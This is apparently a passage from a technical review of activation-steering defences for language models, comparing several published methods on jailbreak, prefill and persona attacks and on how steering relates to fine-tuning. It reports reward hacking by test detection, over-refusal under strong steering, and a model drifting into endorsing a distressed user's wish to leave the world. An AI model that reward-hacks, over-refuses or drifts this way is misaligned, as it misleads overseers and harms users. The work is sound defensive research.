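These results depend on a well-chosen strength. The paper gives it as 0.01, but the rows for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 match its separate results for 0.1. On Ministral, doubling the strength from 0.1 to 0.2 raised over-refusal from 21% to 68% and cut the GSM8K score from 62.6 to 10.3. A developer would have to tune the strength for each model and test the model on harmless requests as carefully as on attacks.

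Tran and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit comes from detection alone. On Gemma, they used the learned barriers only to decide when to apply a fixed steering vector. Attack success fell only from 19.50% to 18.17%. Removing the activation's component along a fixed direction instead lowered it to 12.50%, compared with zero for BarrierSteer. The direction and size of the correction therefore matter as well as its timing, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that an accurate classifier can be a poor guide for steering.

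On Qwen2-1.5B, a BarrierSteer correction took 2.4 milliseconds per token. SaP took 191 milliseconds (79 times as long) with its usual 100 search steps and 140 milliseconds (58 times as long) with a single step. The relative difference in total time is much smaller because the total includes the model's own computation. A full set of test answers took 35 seconds without steering, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

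### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues prove that each correction reduces a violation of the merged barrier to at most e^−α times its previous size. At a strength of α = 0.1, that guarantees a reduction of only about 10%, so one correction may leave the activation outside the safe region. Suppose the safe region is x ≤ 1, the previous activation was at 1.5, and the current one is at 1.6. The corrected value is 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.44, which is still unsafe.

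The proof also assumes that activations move smoothly, as a robot does. But a language model computes a separate activation for each token and never passes through the points between them. Tran and colleagues assume smooth movement only within each step, and recompute the correction at every token. This is reasonable if successive activations are close together or the boundary is nearly flat between them. If the boundary curves sharply, the gradient at one point poorly predicts the barrier's value at another.

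Even if the dynamics assumption holds, the proof applies to the learned barrier, not to harm itself. A kind of harm missing from the training data may lie where every barrier is positive, and BarrierSteer would then not correct it. Layers after the corrected one can also turn an apparently safe activation into harmful text. An automated classifier labelled the training answers as safe or unsafe, and the same classifier scored the test answers. The low attack success rates therefore show that the barriers reproduce this classifier's judgement on new behaviours, possibly including its mistakes. Tran and colleagues accordingly claim no worst-case guarantee about the text.

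### A limit along one direction

Activation capping needs no learned boundary. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to keep chat models in the character developers train them to play, a helpful AI assistant. The models can also play other characters, and some jailbreaks work by assigning one who would agree to a harmful request.

To find the direction that separates the assistant from other characters, the researchers wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role. Another language model judged which answers fully adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those answers for each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation when it answers the same questions as itself, minus the mean of these role averages.

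They also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles differ most. At the middle layer of all three models they studied, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis, where 1 would mean the two were identical. Resemblance to the assistant is therefore close to the main way the roles differ in these models.

Capping sets a minimum τ for the activation's position along the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

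h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along v. With v = (1, 0) and a floor of 2, an activation at (0.5, 3) has a position of 0.5, which is 1.5 too low. The rule adds 1.5 along v and gives (2, 3). An activation at (4, 3) stays where it is. This is the same as a polytope with one facet and no encoder, which is why the nearest safe point has such a simple formula.

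Lu and colleagues chose the floor from the positions of 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and some from the model playing other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. The 25th percentile is also close to the assistant's average position, so the cap probably raises many ordinary activations slightly. Capping one layer had too little effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

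### Results of capping

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful character. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. When asked the same harmful questions without an assigned character, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time, so their training worked well when the prompt didn't change their character.

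Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on Qwen and Llama. This is a relative reduction, so if 65% of attacks succeeded before, about 26% still would. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence barely changed, and a few rose slightly. But Lu and colleagues used the same jailbreaks and tests to choose the layers and the floor, so new prompts might give somewhat worse results.

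Capping also helped when nobody was attacking the model. In long simulated conversations about emotional problems or AI consciousness, the models gradually moved away from the assistant end of the axis. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Given the same messages with capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people. A constraint trained only on answers to harmful requests might miss this kind of failure, because no single message contains a harmful request.

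The axis already has a meaning before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B with the axis from their instruction-tuned versions. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered models more often described supportive human professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Later training seems to build the assistant partly out of these helpful human characters. Lu and colleagues conclude that this training moves a model to one region of the space of characters but ties it there only loosely. A constraint could therefore help keep the model in that region.

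### Where the axis and its floor fall short

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its usual character, not how harmful it is. Lu and colleagues found that models prompted to be an angel or a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). A cap may therefore restrain harmless role-play, and it has no obvious effect on an attack that leaves the model in its usual character.

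The floor also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the floor calibrated on English, and it tended to be furthest below in languages with little text on the web. Capping would therefore change ordinary answers in every language except English, though Yoo and colleagues did not measure how. They found that steering towards the assistant reduced harmful help in nine languages from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis worked only slightly better than the English one, so the direction seems to carry over to other languages better than the floor does.

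Capping can also work along other directions. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used it against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that detects the tests. In long coding sessions by Qwen3.5-27B, they found a direction that separates reasoning in which the model decides to cheat from reasoning in which it declines to. Here the cap sets a maximum on activations in the cheating direction, and it significantly reduced cheating without a comparable loss of ability. Qwen3.5-27B also reasons at length before it acts, whereas Lu and colleagues had tested only models without reasoning training or with reasoning switched off.

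### Sparing harmless requests by design

The methods so far decide whether an activation is unsafe and then correct it, so a wrong decision can spoil a harmless answer. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead looked for a correction that is nearly zero on harmless requests from the start. AlphaSteer multiplies each activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h ← h + λΔh,

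where λ is the strength. Two requirements determine Δ. For harmless prompts, Δh should be zero. For harmful ones, it should equal a refusal vector r, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful prompts that it refuses and on those that it answers.

AlphaSteer meets the first requirement by projecting each activation onto the null space of the harmless activations, meaning all the directions at right angles to every one of them. This removes everything the activation has in common with harmless activations. A second matrix then turns what is left into the refusal vector. This matrix has an exact least-squares solution, so AlphaSteer needs no gradient descent in training or in use.

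Suppose all harmless activations lie on the x-axis. The projection then discards x and keeps y. If a harmful activation lies at (1, 2) and r is (−1, 1), the second matrix has to add (−0.5, 0.5) for each unit of y. With λ = 1, the harmful activation moves to (0, 3), and a harmless one at (3, 0) doesn't move. A harmless activation slightly off the axis, at (3, 0.1), moves by only (−0.05, 0.05).

In practice, the null space is approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and in a space of a few thousand dimensions, hardly any direction is perpendicular to all the resulting activations. They therefore ranked directions by how strongly the harmless activations extend along them and treated the weakest 60% as the null space.

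Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on seven jailbreak methods that were not in its training data. The share of attacks the model refused rose from 48.0% to 91.9% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.6% to 97.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 24.7% to 98.2% on Gemma-2-9B. The average score on four tests of usefulness changed by less than two points on each model. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped almost all the attacks, but it cut the usefulness score on Gemma from 63.8 to 2.4. Conditional steering scored zero on both mathematics tests for all three models, apparently because it misclassified the problems as harmful requests.

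AlphaSteer reduced accuracy on mathematics only slightly, even when its harmless examples included no mathematical prompts. The largest drop from leaving them out was on Qwen2.5-7B, from 95% to 91% on GSM8K. Under an attack with full access to the steering method, the model with AlphaSteer refused 95.5% of the prompts, compared with 57.5% for the undefended model. But AlphaSteer's success can depend heavily on the steering strength, λ. Against one attack that scrambles the text of a request, the model refused 0% of requests at λ = 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5.

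*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which introduces a rival method that sets steering strength separately for each token, reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer. On all three models tested, AlphaSteer reduced general knowledge more than the rival method did for the same benefit. Its losses were largest on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost none. Weaker tuning may partly explain the gap, as with the rerun of SaP, but the gap suggests that a null space from one set of harmless prompts may not protect every kind of use.

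### Triggers, changes and costs

| Method | What triggers a correction | What it changes | Cost while the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaP | The activation violates a facet | Moves the activation to a nearby point that should satisfy all facets | A search of 140 to 191 ms per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B |
| BarrierSteer | A barrier is negative | Cancels movement towards the boundary and pushes away from it | 2.4 ms per corrected token on Qwen2-1.5B |
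| Activation capping | The position along the axis is below the floor | Only the component along the axis | A few vector operations in each of 8 or 16 layers |
| AlphaSteer | No threshold; the correction grows with the part of the activation outside the harmless region | Adds an approximate refusal vector | One matrix multiplication per steered layer |

All three alternatives are fast enough to run on every token, so speed is no longer a strong argument against constraints on activations. Their protection is harder to compare. The BarrierSteer and AlphaSteer experiments both used Gemma-2-9B, but the researchers chose different attacks, which succeeded against the undefended model 19.5% of the time in one experiment and about 75% in the other. Capping had the smallest effect on jailbreaks, but its jailbreak tests used only attacks that change the model's character. It is also the only one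 of the three that its designers tested on conversations that go wrong without an attack.

The methods also depend on earlier training in different ways. BarrierSteer needs examples of safe and unsafe answers, which could come from a model with little safety training. Capping keeps the model near its trained character, so it would also preserve any faults in that character. AlphaSteer depends most directly on safety training, because it computes the refusal vector from prompts the model refuses, and a model that never refuses would provide none.

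## Can a change to activations replace a change to weights?

Weights affect a model's answers only through the activations they produce. If a change to activations could reproduce everything that training does, a constraint on activations would take less compute than alignment training and could replace it rather than complement it. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how far changes to weights and changes to activations are equivalent.

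### Small updates and small shifts

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2, so an input of 3 gives 6. Raising the weight to 2.1 gives 6.3, and so does keeping the weight at 2 and adding 0.15 to the input. For an input of 6, the new weight gives 12.6, and matching that with the old weight requires adding 0.3. A shift that imitates a weight update therefore has to vary with the activation, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same shift every time.

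The same reasoning applies to the small neural network in each transformer layer, which researchers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In most current models it computes

MLP(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h).

The matrices W_g and W_u each multiply the activation h, φ is a nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_d then maps the result, m, back to the size of the residual stream.

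Adila and colleagues compared a small shift in h with a small update to the three matrices. They kept only first-order terms, dropping squares and products of changes, which are tiny when the changes are small. A shift of Δh changes the outputs of W_g and W_u by W_g Δh and W_u Δh, while fine-tuning changes them by ΔW_g h and ΔW_u h. The only other difference is that fine-tuning adds a term, ΔW_d m, from the update to the last matrix, W_d.

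A shift in the MLP's input can't always reproduce the effect of an update to W_d. If W_d has no output along some direction of the residual stream, no input can give the MLP's output a component in that direction. An update to W_d can add one, and so can a shift applied after the MLP. Even when W_d doesn't change, an input shift may not match the weight update, because a single Δh has to reproduce the effects of the changes to both W_g and W_u.

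### Why steering works better after the whole layer

Adding a given shift to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream just afterwards, but the module's position determines what the shift can depend on. A module directly after the MLP computes its shift from the MLP's output alone, while one placed after the whole layer ("post-block") uses the full residual stream, which also contains the attention output and the outputs of earlier layers. If the MLP always output zero, for example, a module directly after it would receive the same input for every prompt and could add only a fixed vector.

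In a Llama model working on Winogrande, a test of common sense, the MLP's output accounted for only 40–70% of the size of the layer's total output. Steering just after the MLP therefore misses much of what fine-tuning changes. A module placed after the whole block can't always exactly copy one placed after the MLP, because it receives the MLP's output already mixed with the rest of the layer's output. Adila and colleagues prove the error is small if the MLP roughly preserves which examples are similar to each other.

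### What neither can express alone

Adila and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to show that fine-tuning and steering still differ. Let x be the part of the residual stream that bypasses the MLP, and F(x) the features the MLP computes from x. Both lie along the first axis, so the base model outputs (x + F(x), 0).

Fine-tuning the MLP's last matrix can rescale F(x) and send some of it to the second axis, which gives (x + α₁F(x), α₂F(x)), but it can't change the x that bypasses the MLP. Post-block steering can change x, but it scales x and F(x) together because they have already been added, which gives (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). Using both methods makes any combination γ₁x + γ₂F(x) possible on the first axis.

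For instance, let F replace negative numbers with zero, and let the task be to output the absolute value of x on the first axis, so that inputs of 2 and −2 both give 2. Fine-tuning fails on −2 because F(−2) is zero, so the output stays at −2 whatever α₁ is. Steering fails because the base model outputs 4 and −2, and no single multiplier turns both into 2. Fine-tuning and steering together can produce −x + 2F(x), which is −2 + 4 = 2 for the first input and 2 + 0 = 2 for the second.

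This argument covers only one layer, with F fixed. Alignment training usually changes many layers, including the matrices inside F, so it has much more freedom than in this example. Steering also has more freedom if x and F(x) point in slightly different directions, but separating them may take very large coefficients.

### How close steering came to fine-tuning

For their experiments, Adila and colleagues placed a small trainable module, or adapter, after every layer:

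h ← h + W₂φ(W₁h).

W₁ compresses the activation to a few numbers, and W₂ expands the result again. In the main comparison, φ was the identity function, so the adapter was linear. The adapter was trained by gradient descent on the same data as the competing methods. The comparison covered four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and six tests of reading, common sense, science, mathematics and long inputs.

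On average across the tests, the adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, while training about 0.04% as many parameters. They beat LoRA, which learns a small low-rank addition to the weights, on both 1B models. But on Qwen3 4B, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning, while the adapters averaged 0.9 below. A simpler version with one fixed vector per layer, closer to ordinary steering, was 1.7 to 4.7 points behind full fine-tuning, depending on the model.

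The adapters also worked with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the two procedures that developers use for alignment. Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned with a nonlinear adapter, won 11.34% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 11.49% after full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a 1.5B reasoning model's score rose from 10.2% to 84.7% with the adapter and to 81.5% with LoRA.

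All of these experiments measured task performance, not refusals, attack success or over-refusal, so they don't establish that an adapter can replace safety training. The adapters also have no threshold and change every activation, as a weight update does, so the results provide little evidence about a constraint that acts only on violations.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how to induce this misalignment by steering alone, without fine-tuning the target model. The researchers ran a fine-tuned model and its base model on the same prompts, averaged the difference between their activations at each layer, and added the resulting vectors to the base model as it ran. A fixed vector can therefore reproduce some of the effects of training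 on a model's behavior, even if it misses those that vary from prompt to prompt.

### Learning the same thing twice

If fine-tuning and steering can express different things, training both at once should work better than either alone. Adila and colleagues first tried this by training LoRA and an adapter together, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone in six of nine combinations of model and test.

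Their explanation is that LoRA and the adapter learn from the same errors. Early in training, gradient descent moves each one mainly towards the output directions in which the model's answers are most wrong. In the Llama model they examined, these directions were nearly the same for both, so the two learned overlapping corrections.

An orthogonality constraint prevents the overlap. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions in which the LoRA update can write, the rule

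W₂ ← (I − VVᵀ)W₂

removes those directions from the adapter's output. If LoRA writes only along (1, 0), for example, an adapter output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). When the researchers compared the shifts that the two parts caused, they found a strong correlation without the rule and almost none with it.

With the orthogonality rule, joint training beat the better of its two parts in six of nine cases. The largest reported gain, 3.8 points over LoRA alone, comes from one reading test on Llama-3.2-1B, where the pair scored 88.5% and LoRA 84.7%. The activation adapter alone scored 86.2%, so the gain over the better part was 2.3 points. A larger LoRA, with slightly more parameters than the pair, scored 88.4%. Joint training without the rule also scored 88.4%, so the rule contributed almost nothing to that result. Across all nine cases, the pair beat the larger LoRA in five, by at most 0.6 points,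 and lost by 5 points in one. These results support the claim that a weight update and an activation shift can do different jobs, but not that combining them brings a large benefit.

The redundancy is the more useful finding for safety, because a developer who trains a model and a correction to its activations on the same harmful examples may end up with two safeguards that fix the same mistakes.

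### Steering that is a weight edit in disguise

Some steering methods don't need to run alongside the model at all, because an engineer can build them into its weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight updates and steering vectors into one formula. A typical step in a model computes Wh + b, where b is a bias, a vector that the step adds whatever its input is. With interventions, this becomes

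(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where m₁ and m₂ set the strengths. LoRA changes only the matrix W, a steering vector changes only the bias b, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength of all three methods on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Increasing the strength made the models favour the target concept more, up to a plateau, but also made their answers less coherent and relevant. The curves were similar for all three methods, so an exaggerated weight update reduces fluency much as strong activation steering does.

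Amplifying a direction by a fixed factor fits into the matrix exactly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, give the formula

W ← W + a·ddᵀW,

where d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the strength. They apply it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. With d = (1, 0) and a = 0.5, a layer that would have written (2, 3) writes (3, 3). At a = −1 the edit removes the direction altogether. This works because multiplying by W and then amplifying are both linear steps, and two linear steps in a row equal a single matrix. The edited model needs no extra computation. But if a layer would have written (0, 3), it still does, so amplification can't introduce a feature that is absent.

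A linear layer needs a bias term to add a constant vector to its output, because a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output. Many current models have no bias terms, so Glass and colleagues say that an engineer can't absorb a constant steering vector into the weights.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that changing weights can approximate adding a bias, even in a model without biases. Syed was trying to stop one such model, the small Qwen3.5-0.8B, from reasoning in circles until it ran out of tokens. Gradient descent, limited to the most influential weights, concentrated its changes on weights that read a few nearly constant entries of the activations. One such entry averages −2.688 with a standard deviation of 0.067, about 2.5% of the mean's magnitude. Because the weights that read this entry multiply a nearly constant number, changing them adds nearly the same vector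 at every token.

To check this, Syed trained only the weights attached to four such entries, then replaced this edit by adding three fixed vectors to the original model. The original model solved 11.5% of 96 mathematics problems, the edited model 42.7%, and the model with the fixed vectors 45.8%. The vectors matched the edit's accuracy, but the model finished its reasoning somewhat less often with them.

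Syed also combined a larger edit of this type with one that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made to the same model. Astra's edit flips and amplifies one direction in two middle layers, so its effect depends on the input. With long reasoning allowed, the model solved 52.1% of problems with Astra's edit, 46.7% with Syed's at half strength and 62.2% with both. Raising Syed's edit to full strength removed the benefit of combining them, and the model solved only 49.7%, less than with Astra's edit alone. All of these edits change weights, but two interventions can complement each other because they do different things, whether they are stored in weights or applied to activations.

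### Why a constraint doesn't fold

Multiplying by a fixed matrix and adding a constant offset can't reproduce a constraint that acts only when an activation violates it. For example, activation capping with a floor of 2 raises an activation of 0.5 along the axis to 2 and leaves one of 4 unchanged. A matrix that keeps 4 at 4 also keeps 0.5 at 0.5. Adding a bias doesn't help, because if multiplying by a constant and adding a bias leaves both 3 and 4 unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged.

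An engineer could still build the cap into the model by adding a neural network with a single hidden unit, since the capping rule is equivalent to h + v·max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0). Training could therefore learn something like a cap, but no edit to the existing matrices reproduces one exactly. The same is true of SaP and BarrierSteer, whose corrections also begin only at a boundary.

AlphaSteer has no such boundary. Its correction is a fixed matrix times the activation, the same form as Adila and colleagues' linear adapter, so it is closer to a weight update than the other three methods are.

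### Borrowing safety from an aligned model

Even if no weight edit can reproduce a constraint, the constraint may still depend on training to produce good answers, as SaP seems to. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this dependence. It took steering vectors from a safety-trained model and used them in models without safety training.

InferAligner fine-tuned separate copies of the pretrained Llama-2 7B on finance, medicine and mathematics, adding ordinary chat conversations to each dataset. It took its steering vectors from Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety, by computing the difference between that model's mean activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts, measured at the last token of the prompt. It computed the same difference in each specialised model, but used it only to detect harmful requests. When it detected one, it added the Llama-2-Chat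 vectors to the specialised model's activations at every token. Otherwise it left the activations unchanged.

In the table, each cell gives the results for finance, medicine and mathematics, in percent.

| Model | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised from pretrained Llama-2 | 38.4 / 31.6 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 21.4 / 42.2 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |
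| The same, with 100 safety examples in training | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.2 | 13.4 / 0.6 / 14.0 | 92.9 / 40.1 / 36.7 |
| Specialised from Llama-2-Chat | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 1.4 / 2.6 | 93.7 / 40.6 / 36.8 |
| Specialised from pretrained Llama-2, with InferAligner | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 42.7 / 39.0 |

InferAligner stopped slightly more attacks than safety training did, without reducing accuracy. But the jailbreaks were ten fixed prompts from 2023 or earlier, none adapted to the defence, and the accuracy tests contained only plainly harmless questions. Wang and colleagues didn't test training and steering together, which they could have done by applying InferAligner to the models specialised from Llama-2-Chat. Attack success in those models was already below 3%, however, so steering could have lowered it only slightly on these attacks.

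Wang and colleagues then replaced the borrowed vectors with the specialised model's own. Adding these hardly reduced attack success. Subtracting them did reduce it, but the answers became vague or irrelevant, whereas the borrowed vectors had produced coherent refusals with reasons. A model without safety training could therefore recognise a harmful request, and its later layers could write a refusal, but they did so when given the direction that safety training had produced, not the model's own harmful-versus-harmless direction.

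A system that only needs to block requests doesn't need such a direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the detector can trigger a standard refusal message when no aligned model exists, though this message won't give reasons specific to the request.

The borrowed vectors even worked in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and was built from Llama-2 through several rounds of further training. With them, LLaVA refused all 100 harmful requests in a test that combined pictures and text.

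### Does training create the directions?

Pretrained models already contain some of what a constraint needs. Uehara and colleagues detected harm in one with high accuracy, and Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis had a recognisable effect in pretrained models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that found refusals, and a refusal direction, in pretrained models. In that work, the refusal direction from an instruction-tuned model also worked in its pretrained version, as InferAligner's vectors did. But in tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the pretrained model's refusal direction steered the trained version much less well than the trained version's own direction did.

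Training therefore seems to alter an existing direction rather than create a new one. This is another reason for developers to refit a constraint after alignment training, besides the possibility that safety information has moved to later layers.

Part of any difference between two models' directions may be measurement noise. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) estimated refusal directions repeatedly from different samples of prompts. The estimates usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9, but only 0.7 to 0.8 in the early and middle layers of trained versions of Qwen3-8B. A moderate mismatch in those layers would therefore be weak evidence that training had changed the direction.

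Developers can also train a model to have more directions that a constraint can use. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that produces several refusal directions at different stages. In the three finished models, adding just one of these directions to the activations of harmless requests often caused refusals. In each model, between four and six of the directions individually reduced compliance to below 80%. A constraint that relies on one refusal direction has a single point of failure, and this training could give it alternatives.

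### Borrowing from a different family

InferAligner copies vectors directly, so both models need activations of the same size and a similar layout, which in practice means they must descend from the same pretrained model. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) introduces CREST, a method that removes this restriction. CREST runs both models on 100 prompts and fits a matrix that converts the guiding model's activations into those of the specialised model.

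For each request, CREST lets the specialised model write a short opening, up to 15 tokens in these tests, and checks its activations for signs of harm. If it finds any, it computes a safety direction in the guiding model, from that model's activation on the opening to its activation on the original request with a safe instruction in front. CREST converts the direction with the matrix and adds it for the next 50 tokens. The specialised model then finishes the answer alone.

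The guiding model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the specialised models came from other families. The share of insecure programs from a coding model fell from 18% to 14%. On a test of safety-sensitive questions, a mathematics model's score rose from 92% to 96%, while a medical model's score stayed at 99%. Scores on ordinary coding, mathematics and medical tests changed by at most one percentage point.

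These gains are small. The drop in insecure code is about 14 of 351 test cases, and Gan and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. Activations also have thousands of entries, so 100 prompts leave most of the conversion matrix undetermined, and a safety direction outside the range of those prompts may convert badly. The results suggest that some safety information can pass between model families, but they are much weaker evidence than InferAligner's results within one family.

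*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes a method for image generators that learns the conversion between models using only harmless prompts, so only the source model needs unsafe examples. If this also works for language models, a developer could fit one constraint on a well-studied model and transfer it to others without collecting harmful text from each.

### What each side contributes

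Training shapes a model's default behaviour on every prompt, including those for which nobody has written a rule. Its effects remain when someone copies the weights, and it adds no computation to each answer. InferAligner's results suggest that training also gives the constraint a direction that leads to a clear and reasoned refusal. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global, persistent and general. But such a change is hard to confine. In their review of earlier work, RLHF often altered behaviour broadly when developers wanted a targeted effect.

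A constraint lets operators control when and how strongly a correction applies. InferAligner acts only after its detector fires, and CREST stops applying its correction after 50 tokens so that the specialised model can use its own knowledge for the rest of the response. Operators can also apply a stronger correction in a public chatbot than in one for medical staff. Folding a correction into the weights makes the model run faster but removes most of this flexibility.

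The same flexibility is a weakness when someone other than the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the constraint, whereas removing trained behaviour requires at least editing the weights. Ostermann and colleagues also caution that steering alone doesn't guarantee robustness, and recommend combining it with monitoring and checks on the model's behaviour.

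## Does steering make a safety-trained model safer?

Steering sometimes makes a safety-trained model safer, but the extra protection is often small. Most experiments, including those on SaP, measure only what steering adds to one fixed amount of safety training. Researchers have to vary the training as well to find out whether steering stops attacks that training misses or mostly those that training already stops.

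Few studies have tested whether steering makes a safety-trained model safer, and even broad studies of combined defences leave the question out. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations drawn from 15 defences against five representative attacks, but all of these defences check or rewrite the text that enters or leaves the model rather than steering its activations.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

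In an early experiment, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024, *Steering Without Side Effects*) varied both steering and safety training. They started with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained extensively for harmlessness, and trained it further for safety with DPO. They then steered both the original model and the further-trained one.

They computed their steering vector from pairs of answers to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying, and added it at every token in layers 2 to 22. They report its strength as a negative number, and values further from zero push the model harder towards refusal.

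Strong steering made the model much less useful. At a strength of −0.75, the success rate of one attack fell from 92% to 74%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 6.53 to 4.67. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversational questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10. The researchers estimate that losing one point is roughly equivalent to halving the pretraining compute. They don't find the drop surprising, since such shifted activations never occurred during the model's training.

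Their remedy, KL-then-steer, is a round of fine-tuning that takes place before any safety steering. It trains the model to answer harmless prompts in the same way whether or not a vector is present. At each step, the training program picks some harmless prompts and a random steering vector, adds the vector to the activations, and compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of the original, unsteered model. It then adjusts the weights, through a LoRA, to make the two sets of probabilities more alike. The quantity it minimises is

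E[D_KL(p_v(· | x) ‖ p(· | x))],

where x is a harmless prompt, p_v gives the probabilities of the model in training with vector v added, and p gives those of the original model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose the original model starts its answer to a harmless question with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time, and a vector changes this to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. It falls to zero if training brings the steered model back to 80% and 20%.

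The random vectors come from contrasts between unpleasant and harmless concepts, such as crime and tennis, and their strength varies from step to step. The program adds no vector in one batch out of eight, which helps the model keep its abilities when it isn't being steered. The procedure used 200,000 prompts and took about 12 hours on one GPU.

Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on jailbreaks after this training, which could in theory have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. They attribute this to jailbreaks looking very different from the ordinary questions used in training. At a strength of −0.5, steering lowered jailbreak success from 20.4% to 17.7% on the KL-then-steer model and from 20.3% to 19.3% on the original. The KL-then-steer model was also more helpful under steering, scoring 6.43 on MT-Bench against the original's 6.05.

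### Adding steering to more safety training

The DPO training was much shorter, taking about 50 minutes on 768 examples. Half were pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and half were ordinary chat. Stickland and colleagues then attacked the models in two ways. The jailbreak test used harmful requests wrapped in ten known jailbreak templates, as well as plain requests. The prefill attack started the model's reply with the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue.

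| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original model | −0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| With DPO | None | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| With DPO | −0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| With KL-then-steer and DPO | None | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| With KL-then-steer and DPO | −0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

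The first four rows compare the model with neither method, with each alone, and with both. Steering alone lowered jailbreak success by 0.8 points, and DPO alone lowered it by 6.0. If these effects added up, using both would give a rate of 20.3 − 0.8 − 6.0 = 13.5%. The measured rate was 13.4%. The same calculation for MT-Bench gives 6.53 − 0.29 − 0.10 = 6.14, and the measured score was 6.17. For the prefill attack it gives 92 − 4 − 14 = 74%, but the measured rate was 80%, slightly worse than the 78% with DPO alone.

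These figures support only tentative conclusions. The researchers halved the steering strength for the DPO models, so the sum combines the effect of one strength with a measurement at another. The prefill test has only 50 requests, so each request counts for two percentage points. Steering therefore lowered the DPO model's score by one request, leaving it three requests short of the predicted 74%. The jailbreak test is larger, probably between 900 and 1,800 prompts judging by its design, but 0.8 points is only about 7 to 14 answers, so the close match with 13.5% may be partly luck.

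DPO lowered jailbreak success by 6.0 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.10. Steering the DPO model then lowered jailbreak success by another 0.9 points and the MT-Bench score by another 0.26. A developer who could do more DPO would have had little reason to steer this model instead.

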